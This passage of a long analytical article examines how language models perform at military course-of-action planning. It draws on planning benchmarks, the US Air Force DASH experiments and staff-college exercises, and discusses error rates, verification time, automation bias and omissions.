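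Gallitelli's third point is opacity. A commander who sees a recommendation without the reasoning behind it may trust it too much or reject it without cause. COA-GPT's plans are easy to read, since each consists of 16 commands and a short summary. It is harder to find out why the model chose a plan. The summary includes reasons, but the model generates these as it does any other text, and they may not match what led it to the plan.

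An officer could investigate by changing the input, such as deleting the enemy's artillery, to see whether the plan changes. One comparison would not be enough, because the plan might have changed even with the same input. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot was then running on GPT-4 Turbo, the same model that COA-GPT used for text.

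Much of Gallitelli's criticism applies to any planning software that relies on a simulator. He observes that COA-GPT's metrics do not account for friction, the accumulation of accidents and delays that Clausewitz considered inseparable from war. A better simulator could include breakdowns, false reports and lost radio contact. It would still not show whether a language model can work out a long series of actions that depend on one another, a question researchers have studied mostly outside the military.

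### How well language models plan

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group, uses puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In early results, GPT-4 performed poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) describes how the group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems, each with three to five blocks.

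In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8 percent of 600 planning puzzles. It solved 52.8 percent when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects but kept the logic the same, and 37.3 percent when they randomized the names. Its performance also dropped quickly on 110 harder problems with ordinary names.

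Newer models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks or passengers. Each model had one attempt and no tools. A program called VAL checked that each plan used only allowed actions and reached the goal. The researchers ran conventional planners on the same problems, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition. The table gives the number of problems solved.

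| | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

A conventional planner uses only the formal rules, so disguising the names makes no difference to it. If a language model performs worse when the names are disguised, the size of the drop indicates how much it relies on the usual meanings of words. A model that relies on them might go wrong when a battle has, say, a bridge that can't carry tanks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the drop is now below 6 percent. This may partly be because it often recognized four of the eight puzzles in disguise, but it also did nearly as well as before on the four it never recognized.

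Results varied widely by type of problem, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, solved 23. Coordinating several planetary rovers is closer to a brigade's work, and on those problems Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips.

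All these problems are simpler than war in important ways. The planner knows the complete starting situation, no opponent interferes, and any valid plan counts as a success, however wasteful. Corrêa and colleagues also left out problems with durations and numerical quantities. CADET had to handle both from the start, because guns take time to move and can run out of shells.

### What happens when plans grow long

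A small error rate adds up over a long plan. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, has a 78 percent chance of completing 25 steps without a mistake but only a 13 percent chance of completing 200. But Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a puzzle about an elevator. The error rate must be very low on that kind of problem, at least.

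In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result. They simplified Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, so that planning far ahead was the main difficulty. The reasoning models they tested did consistently worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The choice of models and puzzles may account for some of the disagreement. Length alone is also a poor measure of difficulty. An elevator plan can be long just because there are many passengers to serve one after another. In ordinary Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

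*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that early, short-sighted choices are a common cause of failure. Models that judged one step at a time left the correct path early and rarely returned to it, even in puzzles that involved no chance. They did much better when the system explored each option's later consequences before choosing. In the river example, a short-sighted planner might send the reserve battalion to the bridge at 23:00 to make the feint more convincing, and have no reserve left when the enemy's tanks arrive at the ford.

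Agents show a similar pattern. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analyzes more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As the tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and forgotten information became the main causes of failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still treats it as an open question whether reliability on long tasks scales at all.

### Pairing a model with a checker

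Kambhampati's group proposed a remedy that does not require the model to be reliable. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a loop in which a language model proposes a plan and separate critics, which can be programs or people, examine it. If a critic finds a fault, the fault is reported to the model, which writes a new draft. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) explains that the work is divided this way because the model is good at producing ideas, while any guarantee has to come from the verifier. In the travel-planning version described in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the loop stops when all critics agree or after ten rounds.

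For the river crossing, the model's first draft might assign the guns to shell the bridge until 02:00 and to protect the ford from 01:00. A scheduler like CADET's would flag that the guns have two tasks between 01:00 and 02:00. The second draft might end the shelling at 01:00 but use two floating bridges. A program with the equipment list would flag that the brigade has only one, and the third draft would then pass both checks.

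In another arrangement, the model translates the problem into a formal planning language and a conventional planner solves it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), this raised GPT-5.4's scores to 100 percent on three of four *PlanBench* tasks and above 90 percent on the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing, because it already solved about 97 percent by itself. Monti and colleagues found only modest gains from similar tools on their Sokoban puzzles. If the model translates the problem incorrectly, the planner will solve the wrong problem.

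A checker reduces the need for a good model but doesn't remove it, because a checker that misses only a few faults can still let through many bad plans when most drafts are bad. Suppose it accepts every good plan and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the bad ones. If 30 percent of the model's drafts are good, about 10 percent of the accepted plans will be bad. If only 5 percent of the drafts are good, nearly half of the accepted plans will be bad.

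The checker has the complete rules and the true starting position in a puzzle, but in war it has only a description that someone wrote, which may be out of date, and a list of enemy moves that an intelligent enemy will try to depart from. It can also pass a plan that misses the commander's intent, like the one where the brigade digs in at the ford. An officer can judge some of these things, and *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* offers formal guarantees only where they are possible.

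Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no wrong statement to find. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured them in mission analysis, the step before anyone drafts a COA. Twenty language models wrote briefs on invented crises from files of ten to twelve documents. The files were incomplete and partly contradictory, as real ones are. Military planners had written 1,257 requirements for the briefs, and another language model graded the briefs against them. Its grades agreed with the majority of a panel of four planners on 78 percent of a sample.

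The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, and 33 percent when the model had to infer it. About 60 percent of the failures were outright omissions. In one scenario, a table named seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the passage three times but referred only to "willing regional partners." A program that checks citations would not catch this omission, and a staff officer relying on the brief would not know which embassies to call.

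The models also made three to five errors per brief that the planners had listed in advance as harmful. One such error was reporting a suspected attacker as confirmed when the intelligence summary gave only moderate confidence. A checker that takes its facts from the brief will test the whole plan against that error without noticing it.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by human staffs, so the 62 percent figure can't be compared with what officers would achieve. The planners on their panel also often disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement. A 3,000-word limit cut off many of the briefs, although the models' weakest areas were the same among those that fitted. The finding about omissions is more useful than the overall score because it identifies the kind of fault officers should look for.

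### The parts a full system needs

COA-GPT received its mission and the enemy's positions as ready-made inputs. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes what would have to supply this information. The three researchers work in South Korea, at the defense ministry, a university and the state weapons research agency. Their design is a proposal that they have not yet validated in simulation.

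The process starts with intelligence preparation of the battlefield, the continuous study of terrain, weather and the enemy. Simple rules are enough to mark out the area of operations. Other programs combine roads, rivers, high ground and weather into a map of where forces can move. To locate the enemy, the system takes a template of how enemy doctrine arranges units, fits it to the terrain, and adds reports from drones and other sensors. A generative model then estimates where the unseen units are. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. Planners need this distinction to know which parts of a plan depend on estimates, but COA-GPT's list of coordinates lacked it.

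A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the stated and implied tasks. Park and colleagues say this phase needs more precision than any other, because a mistake in it spoils all the later phases. The models in *MA-Bench* met only about 42 percent of the requirements for identifying tasks, so this part of the design would need close human review.

The remaining parts generate COAs, play them in a wargame and present a recommendation. Park and colleagues want the system to show how it reached each estimate and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. They reject a single model that goes straight from raw data to a plan, because nobody could trace its reasoning. They leave the final decision to the commander.

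They are too optimistic about some of the components. They write that current AI can generate all possible COAs, although even a single brigade has far too many possible plans for one night. They would also train the wargame on COAs that experts, doctrine and military history recommend, so, like CADET's casualty formula, it would partly reproduce the opinions of the people it is supposed to help. The wargame plays the friendly COAs against the enemy's most likely one, so it might never test the ford plan against a defender who sends the tanks east.

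## The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The system that Park and colleagues designed exists only on paper, but the US Air Force has had its personnel use planning software in simulated battles. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, used tools that software developers had two weeks to build. The plans were much smaller than a brigade's. A COA might cover a single target and the aircraft, weapons and support for attacking it.

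### How a sprint worked

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each DASH sprint tested software for one of them. Suppose an enemy missile launcher appears on a coast. DASH 1, in April, covered the actions a crew could take against it, such as bombing it, jamming its radar or leaving it alone, and which of these the rules of engagement allowed. DASH 2, in July, covered the choice of weapon. If the crew decides to destroy the launcher, the software ranks the available aircraft, ships and missiles. DASH 3, in September, covered the rest of the attack, including tankers, jamming aircraft, routes and timing.

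Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for DASH 1, and six companies and a military team built tools for each of DASH 2 and DASH 3. American and Canadian battle managers tried out the tools in DASH 1, and British operators joined them for DASH 3. The Air Force has not named the companies. One of them, Raft, has announced that its entry included large language models, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. The other tools may have worked quite differently, so the results are not a test of language models specifically.

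Each sprint began with the battle managers fighting a simulated battle using their usual tools while the developers watched. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the developers then wrote their software and tried it in further simulations, with battle managers telling them what was wrong with it. In DASH 2, these practice battles lasted 45 minutes. At the end, the Air Force compared the crews' performance with and without the software.

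Because the crews worked by hand first, some of their later improvement may have come from practice. The second battle was "similar but not identical" to the first, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Crews therefore couldn't reuse their old answers, but they could still get used to the type of problem. The CADET trial at Fort Leavenworth had a better design, because one group started by hand and the other started with the software.

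The Air Force measured the speed, number and quality of the answers. In its public accounts, it does not explain who judged the quality, what counted as an error, or whether the judges knew which answers came from a machine. The officers who graded CADET's plans for Kott and colleagues did not know which plans were machine-made.

### The reported results

Most of the figures come from three official press releases: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) on DASH 1; the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) on DASH 2; and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* on DASH 3. The DASH 2 speed figure comes from DefenseScoop's interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program.

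| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Crews with software decided 7 times faster | Software answered 16 times faster | Software was up to 90 percent faster |
| Quantity | 3 times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure released |
| Quality | Machine errors "on par" with human errors | Accuracy "on par" with humans | 97 percent of the best tool's options viable, 48 percent of the humans' |

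The DASH 2 tools answered in under ten seconds. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. For one tool, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The share of invalid ones would have fallen from about 30 percent to less than 10, so a single fault must have caused at least two thirds of its errors. Developers could remove most of the errors by fixing that fault, but a crew using the tool before anyone had found it would keep getting the same mistake.

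The claims about speed are hard to reconcile. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the program, recalls that the software took about eight seconds to generate ten COAs, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses these figures to calculate a 400-fold difference in time per COA, far above Ohlund's 16-fold.

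Claude's figure for the machines is roughly consistent with the press release, since ten COAs in eight seconds is 4,500 an hour. The human figures are further apart. If 6,000 options was 30 times the human output, the humans produced 200 in an hour, but three in 16 minutes is only about 11 an hour. The Air Force was probably comparing different crews, tools or tasks. The software was clearly much faster at producing options, but no single multiple describes the difference.

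### Claude's account of the errors

Claude's account was more cautious than the press releases. He told reporters that the machine-made COAs in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In his example, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. He attributed such mistakes to the two-week schedule, which was too short to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

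The Air Force was partly responsible for the mistakes. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. The software therefore could not account for the weather, which a battle manager would consider without being told to.

Claude's remarks are consistent with the claim that the tools were as accurate as people if people also made many mistakes. In DASH 3, more than half of the human options were not viable, so a tool "on par" with that would be wrong more often than right. The DASH 2 crews may have done better because their task was simpler, but the Air Force has not released their error rate. Without it, "on par" gives little indication of whether a commander could rely on the software.

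Ohlund's statement that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3 does not settle the matter either. A hallucination is something the software makes up, such as a squadron that does not exist. In Claude's example, the aircraft, weapon and target could all be real, and the option would still fail because the software left out a relevant condition. A tool could make that mistake in every option without hallucinating. In its headline, The War Zone misleadingly calls the DASH 2 errors hallucinations.

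It is also unclear whether DASH 3 gave the tools a chance to repeat the mistake. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the staff added its effects by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. Finney told SIGNAL Media (*Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*) that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, while Ohlund said it was not a primary one. Rerouting aircraft from a closed airfield is a different problem from noticing that cloud will block a sensor's view. The 97 percent figure therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the fault Claude described.

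### Testing the 97 percent against the 48 percent

The headline comparison of DASH 3 is between the best machine tool and typical human performance. The Air Force has not released the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. Picking the best tool after seeing the results also inflates its score, as picking the top COA from many drafts does. If seven equally good tools each had a 70 percent chance of solving any given problem, and each tried 20 problems, the top scorer would on average solve about 83 percent. Luck of this sort could explain part of the gap between 48 and 97 percent, but not all of it.

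The conditions were also hard on the humans, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants had trained for air operations. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike, but others involved tracing a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put the crews under time pressure. They replaced the classified data that battle managers normally use with unclassified approximations, because certifying new software for the classified networks might have taken months.

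Humans and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages on the commander's intent and the performance of various missiles and jammers. According to Ohlund, the humans were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. But the company behind the 97 percent tool had first adjusted all the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form its software could use. The score is partly due to that human work, which somebody would have to keep doing in a war as new information came in.

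The result still has some value, because real battles are also stressful and present crews with problems their training did not cover. DASH 3 is reasonable evidence that software can help people who have to absorb a lot of unfamiliar information in an hour, but much weaker evidence that software would beat experienced planners at work they do every day. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

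Another problem with the percentages is that they count every plan drafted, while a crew needs only one good plan and the number of bad ones it discards matters little. If a crew drafts three options, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52<sup>3</sup>, or about 86 percent, though the crew still has to recognize a viable one. The share of chosen plans that were viable, with and without the software, would be a more useful figure, but the Air Force has not released it for DASH 3.

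Finally, a viable option may be a poor one. A plan to guard the drifting ship might have enough fighters, fuel and time, yet leave an airbase undefended to protect an empty vessel. Two plans that are viable separately may also be impossible to carry out together if both rely on the same tanker. Scoring each option separately will miss such conflicts, which matter more when a crew has 20 problems to solve in an hour.

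### How long it takes to check the options

If people have to check the machine's options, the time they spend should count toward the total. 6,000 solutions to 20 problems works out to 300 per problem. If 70 percent are valid, 90 of the 300 are wrong, and if 97 percent are valid, nine are wrong. The operator does not know which ones. At one minute per option, checking them all takes five hours for one problem and 100 hours for all 20, so the eight seconds that the software needed to answer are a negligible part of the total.

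No sensible crew would check all 300. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options, often with reasons, so an operator could start at the top and stop after finding enough good ones. If errors are spread randomly through the list, the average time is

total time = machine time + (options wanted × time per check) ÷ share of valid options

If the operator wants three valid options, as many as Claude's human crew drafted in 16 minutes, the software takes 8 seconds to produce its list. At 70 percent validity and one minute per check, finding three valid options then takes an average of 3 ÷ 0.7 minutes, for a total of about 4.4 minutes. That is 3.6 times faster than working by hand, although the software delivered its list 120 times faster. At 97 percent validity, the crew would be about 5 times faster. Faster software could save at most 8 seconds, because the rest of the time goes into checking.

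The result also depends on how long a proper check takes. One minute may be enough to confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel, but subtle faults like those Claude described could take longer to find. At five minutes per check and 70 percent validity, the operator needs about 22 minutes, which is longer than planning by hand, so checking can take up all the time saved by faster drafting. This comparison somewhat favors the human crew, whose three options may also contain errors.

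Errors may also cluster at the top of the list. If the software ignores cloud, and an infrared missile is otherwise the cheapest and closest weapon, options with that missile will fill the first places, and the operator will reject many in a row before reaching a good one. Some evidence from civilian-style decision aids suggests that recommendations don't always save time. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots, reports that decisions with AI recommendations were slower than expected, although 14 pilots stressed that the ranking helped them focus on good options.

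Software could do much of the checking. For example, it could apply a rule that rejects infrared weapons when there is cloud over the target, and check all 300 options in a fraction of a second. The filter could also be strict enough to reject many valid options, because a crew that starts with 300 would still have plenty left. Suppose 210 of the options are valid and 90 are invalid, and the filter removes 95 percent of the invalid ones and, by mistake, half of the valid ones. That leaves 105 valid options and four or five invalid ones, so about 96 percent of the remaining list is valid.

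Filtering works only if developers can state the fault as a rule and the filter has the data to apply it. In DASH 2 the software had no weather variables, so a filter using the same data would have passed every infrared missile. A filter would also pass any fault its developers had not thought of, and it would not show which of the remaining 105 options best serves the commander's intent. It is well suited to errors of fuel, range, timing and known sensor limits, but the crew still needs someone who can judge the rest of the plan.

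In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command and control programs, suggests limiting the software to narrow uses at first, so that operators still have a good intuition of what the results should look like and can check them. DASH 3 did nearly the opposite by setting problems that the operators had not trained for. People whose own options were viable only 48 percent of the time may not be good judges of a machine's options for the same problems. One sergeant in DASH 2 said he wanted such software because he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The software is most useful to someone in his position, but he is also less likely to notice when it misuses one of those systems, such as a destroyer.

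The amount of output also affects who is in control. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that with a human "on the loop," the computer makes, sorts and prioritizes the recommendations, and the human makes some final decisions. An operator who reads only the top five of 300 options chooses among those five, but the ranking software has already eliminated the other 295. Whoever sets the ranking criteria therefore has a large influence on the battle, and a crew would need to know those criteria.

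### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One tool proposed actions against a target, a second matched weapons to them, and a third added the supporting forces. According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the different companies' tools. Members of the Space Force joined the crews, whose job included finding weaknesses in the software's logic.

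Errors add up across linked tools as they do over the steps of a long plan. If each of the three tools independently gives a valid answer 97 percent of the time, about 91 percent of the final plans are valid. At 70 percent each, only 34 percent are. A later tool might catch an earlier one's mistake, but it might also build an otherwise sound plan around the wrong weapon.

The Air Force has not released validity figures for MASH. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was unfinished, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. The team also had a week of practice by then, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

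Another sprint followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the crews' performance during each trial, but gives no results for speed or accuracy. All the public figures on the series still seem to come from press releases and interviews, with no technical report that would let outsiders check the scoring. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where crews must weigh one advantage against another. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but judges will find it harder to agree on which answers are valid.

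## Language models in planning exercises at US staff colleges

The crews in the DASH experiments dealt with one target or one disabled ship at a time. Students at US staff colleges, which prepare officers for senior staff work and command, have used language models on much larger problems, such as a campaign across the Pacific. Accounts of this work come from the Army War College, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College and the Army's Command and General Staff College. Most of the writers ran or took part in the exercises they describe. They usually followed only a few teams and seldom compared them with similar teams that planned without a model. The models they identify mostly date from 2024 and early 2025.

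### A flawed first plan at the Army War College

In late May 2025 the US Army War College tried out Donovan, a planning assistant made by Scale AI, in a week-long secret-level wargame. According to the college's *Issue Papers*, this was the first classified wargame about the war plans of a theater army, the Army headquarters for a whole region, in this case North America.

Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report three faults in Donovan. It guessed movement times instead of calculating them. It could not reason properly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It also lost track of earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory. Developers can reduce all three faults by connecting a model to a calculator, a route finder and a store of notes. But the program that paid for Donovan's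 licenses could not pay for further development, so the faults remained. The game therefore tested one product as the Army had bought it, more than language models in general.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that relied on Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a game about the Pacific on July 18, 2025. The organizers had at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of what they had seen in earlier games. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realized the plan would not work. One of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

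They attribute the delay to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to shape later thinking. Anchoring can occur without special trust in machines. If a colleague opens the discussion of the river crossing by sketching an attack on the road bridge, the staff may spend the next hour deciding where to put the artillery for that attack and never look for a ford. A language model can have the same effect, and it can produce a finished-looking plan before anyone has studied the map.

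The game fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. CADET's developers observed that staffs also overlook resource limits when they plan by hand, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how long a team without Donovan would have taken to find the mistake. The remark came from one player, after the team had found the flaw. In another exercise that month, students finished with a proposal far less aggressive than the one Donovan had first recommended, so people do not always stay close to the first answer they get.

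### Whether to think before or after consulting the model

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to work on a problem themselves before giving it to a model. This reduces anchoring and gives the staff two separate chances to notice a mistake. Suppose the staff and the model each overlook a serious constraint in 30 percent of plans. If they work independently, both overlook it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent of cases. If the staff starts from the model's draft, and this doubles the staff's chance of overlooking a constraint that the draft omits, both overlook it in 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent.

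The benefit depends on someone investigating the differences between the two plans. People can become anchored to their own first idea, and a staff that has spent three hours on the bridge plan may dismiss a better one from the model. Thinking first also uses some of the time the model was supposed to save. A staff in a hurry could compromise by having each officer write down the main constraints and one rough COA before anyone opens the software.

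The calculation also assumes that the model has not seen the staff's work. If the officers paste their own analysis into the prompt, the model may leave out the same things they did.

### Whether a model can form a new hypothesis

Something like this may have happened on July 1, 2025, when new Army strategists used Donovan in an exercise that required them to propose a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission at the end and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news.

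Wilcox and Metcalf of the War College take this as evidence that generative models cannot reason abductively. Abduction usually means inferring the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. For instance, if the enemy's guns suddenly stop firing at the ford, an officer might infer that the guns are being moved to a new position. Wilcox and Metcalf use the word more broadly, for "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable."

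Wilcox and Metcalf had made this argument in May 2025, before either July exercise, in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. They reason that generative models learn patterns from existing text and can therefore only predict from what has gone before. Because command decisions often have no precedent, they argue, a model cannot make them. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them.

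The argument is weak where it infers what a model can produce from how it learns. Officers also learn from past wars, and they can still combine old ideas into a new plan. Tests are needed to find out whether a model can do this.

The Taiwan exercise is a poor test of abduction because the missing idea was not new. People have written a great deal about Taiwan as a cause of conflict between China and the United States, and GPT-4o's training text would have included much of it. Donovan failed to mention something familiar, as the models in *MA-Bench* often did. The students made the same omission, which doesn't show that they are unable to form hypotheses. The organizers could have asked Donovan which regional interests the proposals neglected, to test whether it could make the connection when prompted. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that no amount of prompting helps if the model is limited, but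 they don't describe trying this. The July 18 game has even less to do with abduction, since noticing a shortage of resources mostly requires comparing two lists.

The anecdotes do support a narrower warning, that a staff shouldn't count on a model to identify what is missing from both the scenario and the staff's own papers.

A later exercise gives some evidence against the broader claim. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at the Command and General Staff College that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's model Claude to judge which of five courses of action an enemy was following. After 40 incoming reports, Claude put the chance of an envelopment in the east at 60 to 65 percent and of an attack further west at 30 to 35 percent. The evidence conflicted because the enemy's main body was moving east while its heavy bridging equipment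 was in the west, where it seemed excessive for a diversion. Claude suggested that the enemy might be preparing both attacks and would send its follow-on brigade wherever the first breakthrough came.

That is abduction in the usual sense, and the two-way attack is not among the five options in the assessment's summary. But a two-way attack is a well-known military idea, so the exercise does not show that Claude could cope with something unprecedented. The students gave the bridging equipment more weight than Claude did. Noll and McConnell do not say what the enemy was actually doing, so it is unclear whose judgment was better.

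Newer models also depend less on familiar wording. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well with disguised names as with ordinary ones. These puzzles have fixed rules and do not require guessing what an enemy is hiding, but the results make it hard to argue that models can only repeat patterns they have seen.

### When Marine students turned to the model

The War College games show what can go wrong when a team uses a model, but at the Marine college many students soon stopped using theirs. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate, covers the college's five planning exercises in the academic year 2024–25. In four of them, a small number of students had a tool that could run different language models. The evidence comes from student surveys and the vendor's records of how often students used the tool.

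Students used the language model most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less when developing and comparing courses of action. Those who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence may have brought better results. But the average rating would also have risen if students who got poor answers stopped using the model, even if nobody's answers improved.

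Chapa and Cantu attribute the early use to the kind of thinking involved. In mission analysis, a staff tries to produce many ideas before sorting them. If a model lists 20 things that could stop the brigade from crossing the river, the staff can easily cross out the foolish ones. The danger is that the list may omit something important. In *MA-Bench*, models did badly at identifying the tasks in a mission. This means the students used the tool most in a step where a staff can't rely on its answers to be complete.

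They also used it more outside their own fields. One artillery officer was much keener to consult it when an exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties and found the model's answers redundant. Others were enthusiastic but could not get useful results because they had little experience with such tools. The Army has this problem too. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* reports that nearly two thirds of the 130 students who took a new AI course at the Army's staff college in 2026 had little or no experience of using AI in operations.

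Students also preferred to ask one another questions and argue over the options rather than consult the model. To give the model a larger role in the planning team, Chapa and Cantu would train a few members to coach the rest, write prompt templates in advance, and require the team to consult the model at set points, such as mission analysis, course-of-action comparison and risk assessment. Members would compare their own analysis with the model's, which at least requires them to think first.

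There is little evidence for requiring students to use the model. Usage records show when students consulted it, but not whether it improved their plans. An artillery officer who asks about artillery and learns nothing new may be right not to ask again. The conversations students had instead of using the model may also have been the most useful part of the exercise, since a team comes to understand its plan by talking it through.

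### Language models as wargame umpires

On November 12, 2025, 32 students at the Command and General Staff College wargamed their own courses of action, and a language model determined the outcomes. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* is an account by instructors and students involved in the exercise. The students, in two groups, were planning for a joint task force in the Pacific. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks, purposes and grid locations in a synchronization matrix. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and intelligence. The officers conferred for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected what they thought was wrong, and started the next turn.

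The two groups completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. If the two groups played separately, each completed four or five turns, which is still a large gain in speed. The exercise is one of the few with a comparison group.

The authors also report that students with the model identified 40 percent more risks and branches. If a group working by hand found ten in two turns, a group with the model would have found 14 in at least four, which is fewer per turn. The extra turns seem to have helped, but by much less than their number suggests. The authors also count the nine turns as 900, because the model supposedly ran hundreds of random variations within each. Repeating one decision with different random outcomes shows how much depends on luck, but officers still make only one decision. The system's listed components also don't include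 a separate simulator, and without one a language model may write down a plausible spread of results instead of calculating it.

In the sixth turn, the model reported a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not noticed. This could be an advantage, because tracking fuel is tedious and people under pressure do it badly. But the model was also keeping the game's fuel accounts, and nobody reports checking them by hand. If it had added up the consumption wrongly, the players would have been working on a shortage created by that error.

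The officers repeatedly corrected the model. They made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated missile salvos, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built the system, says in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) that users should not accept the first answer. It is harder to know what the officers missed. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1,000 words take about four minutes to read, far longer than the officers spent conferring, though they may have read the text beforehand or divided it among themselves.

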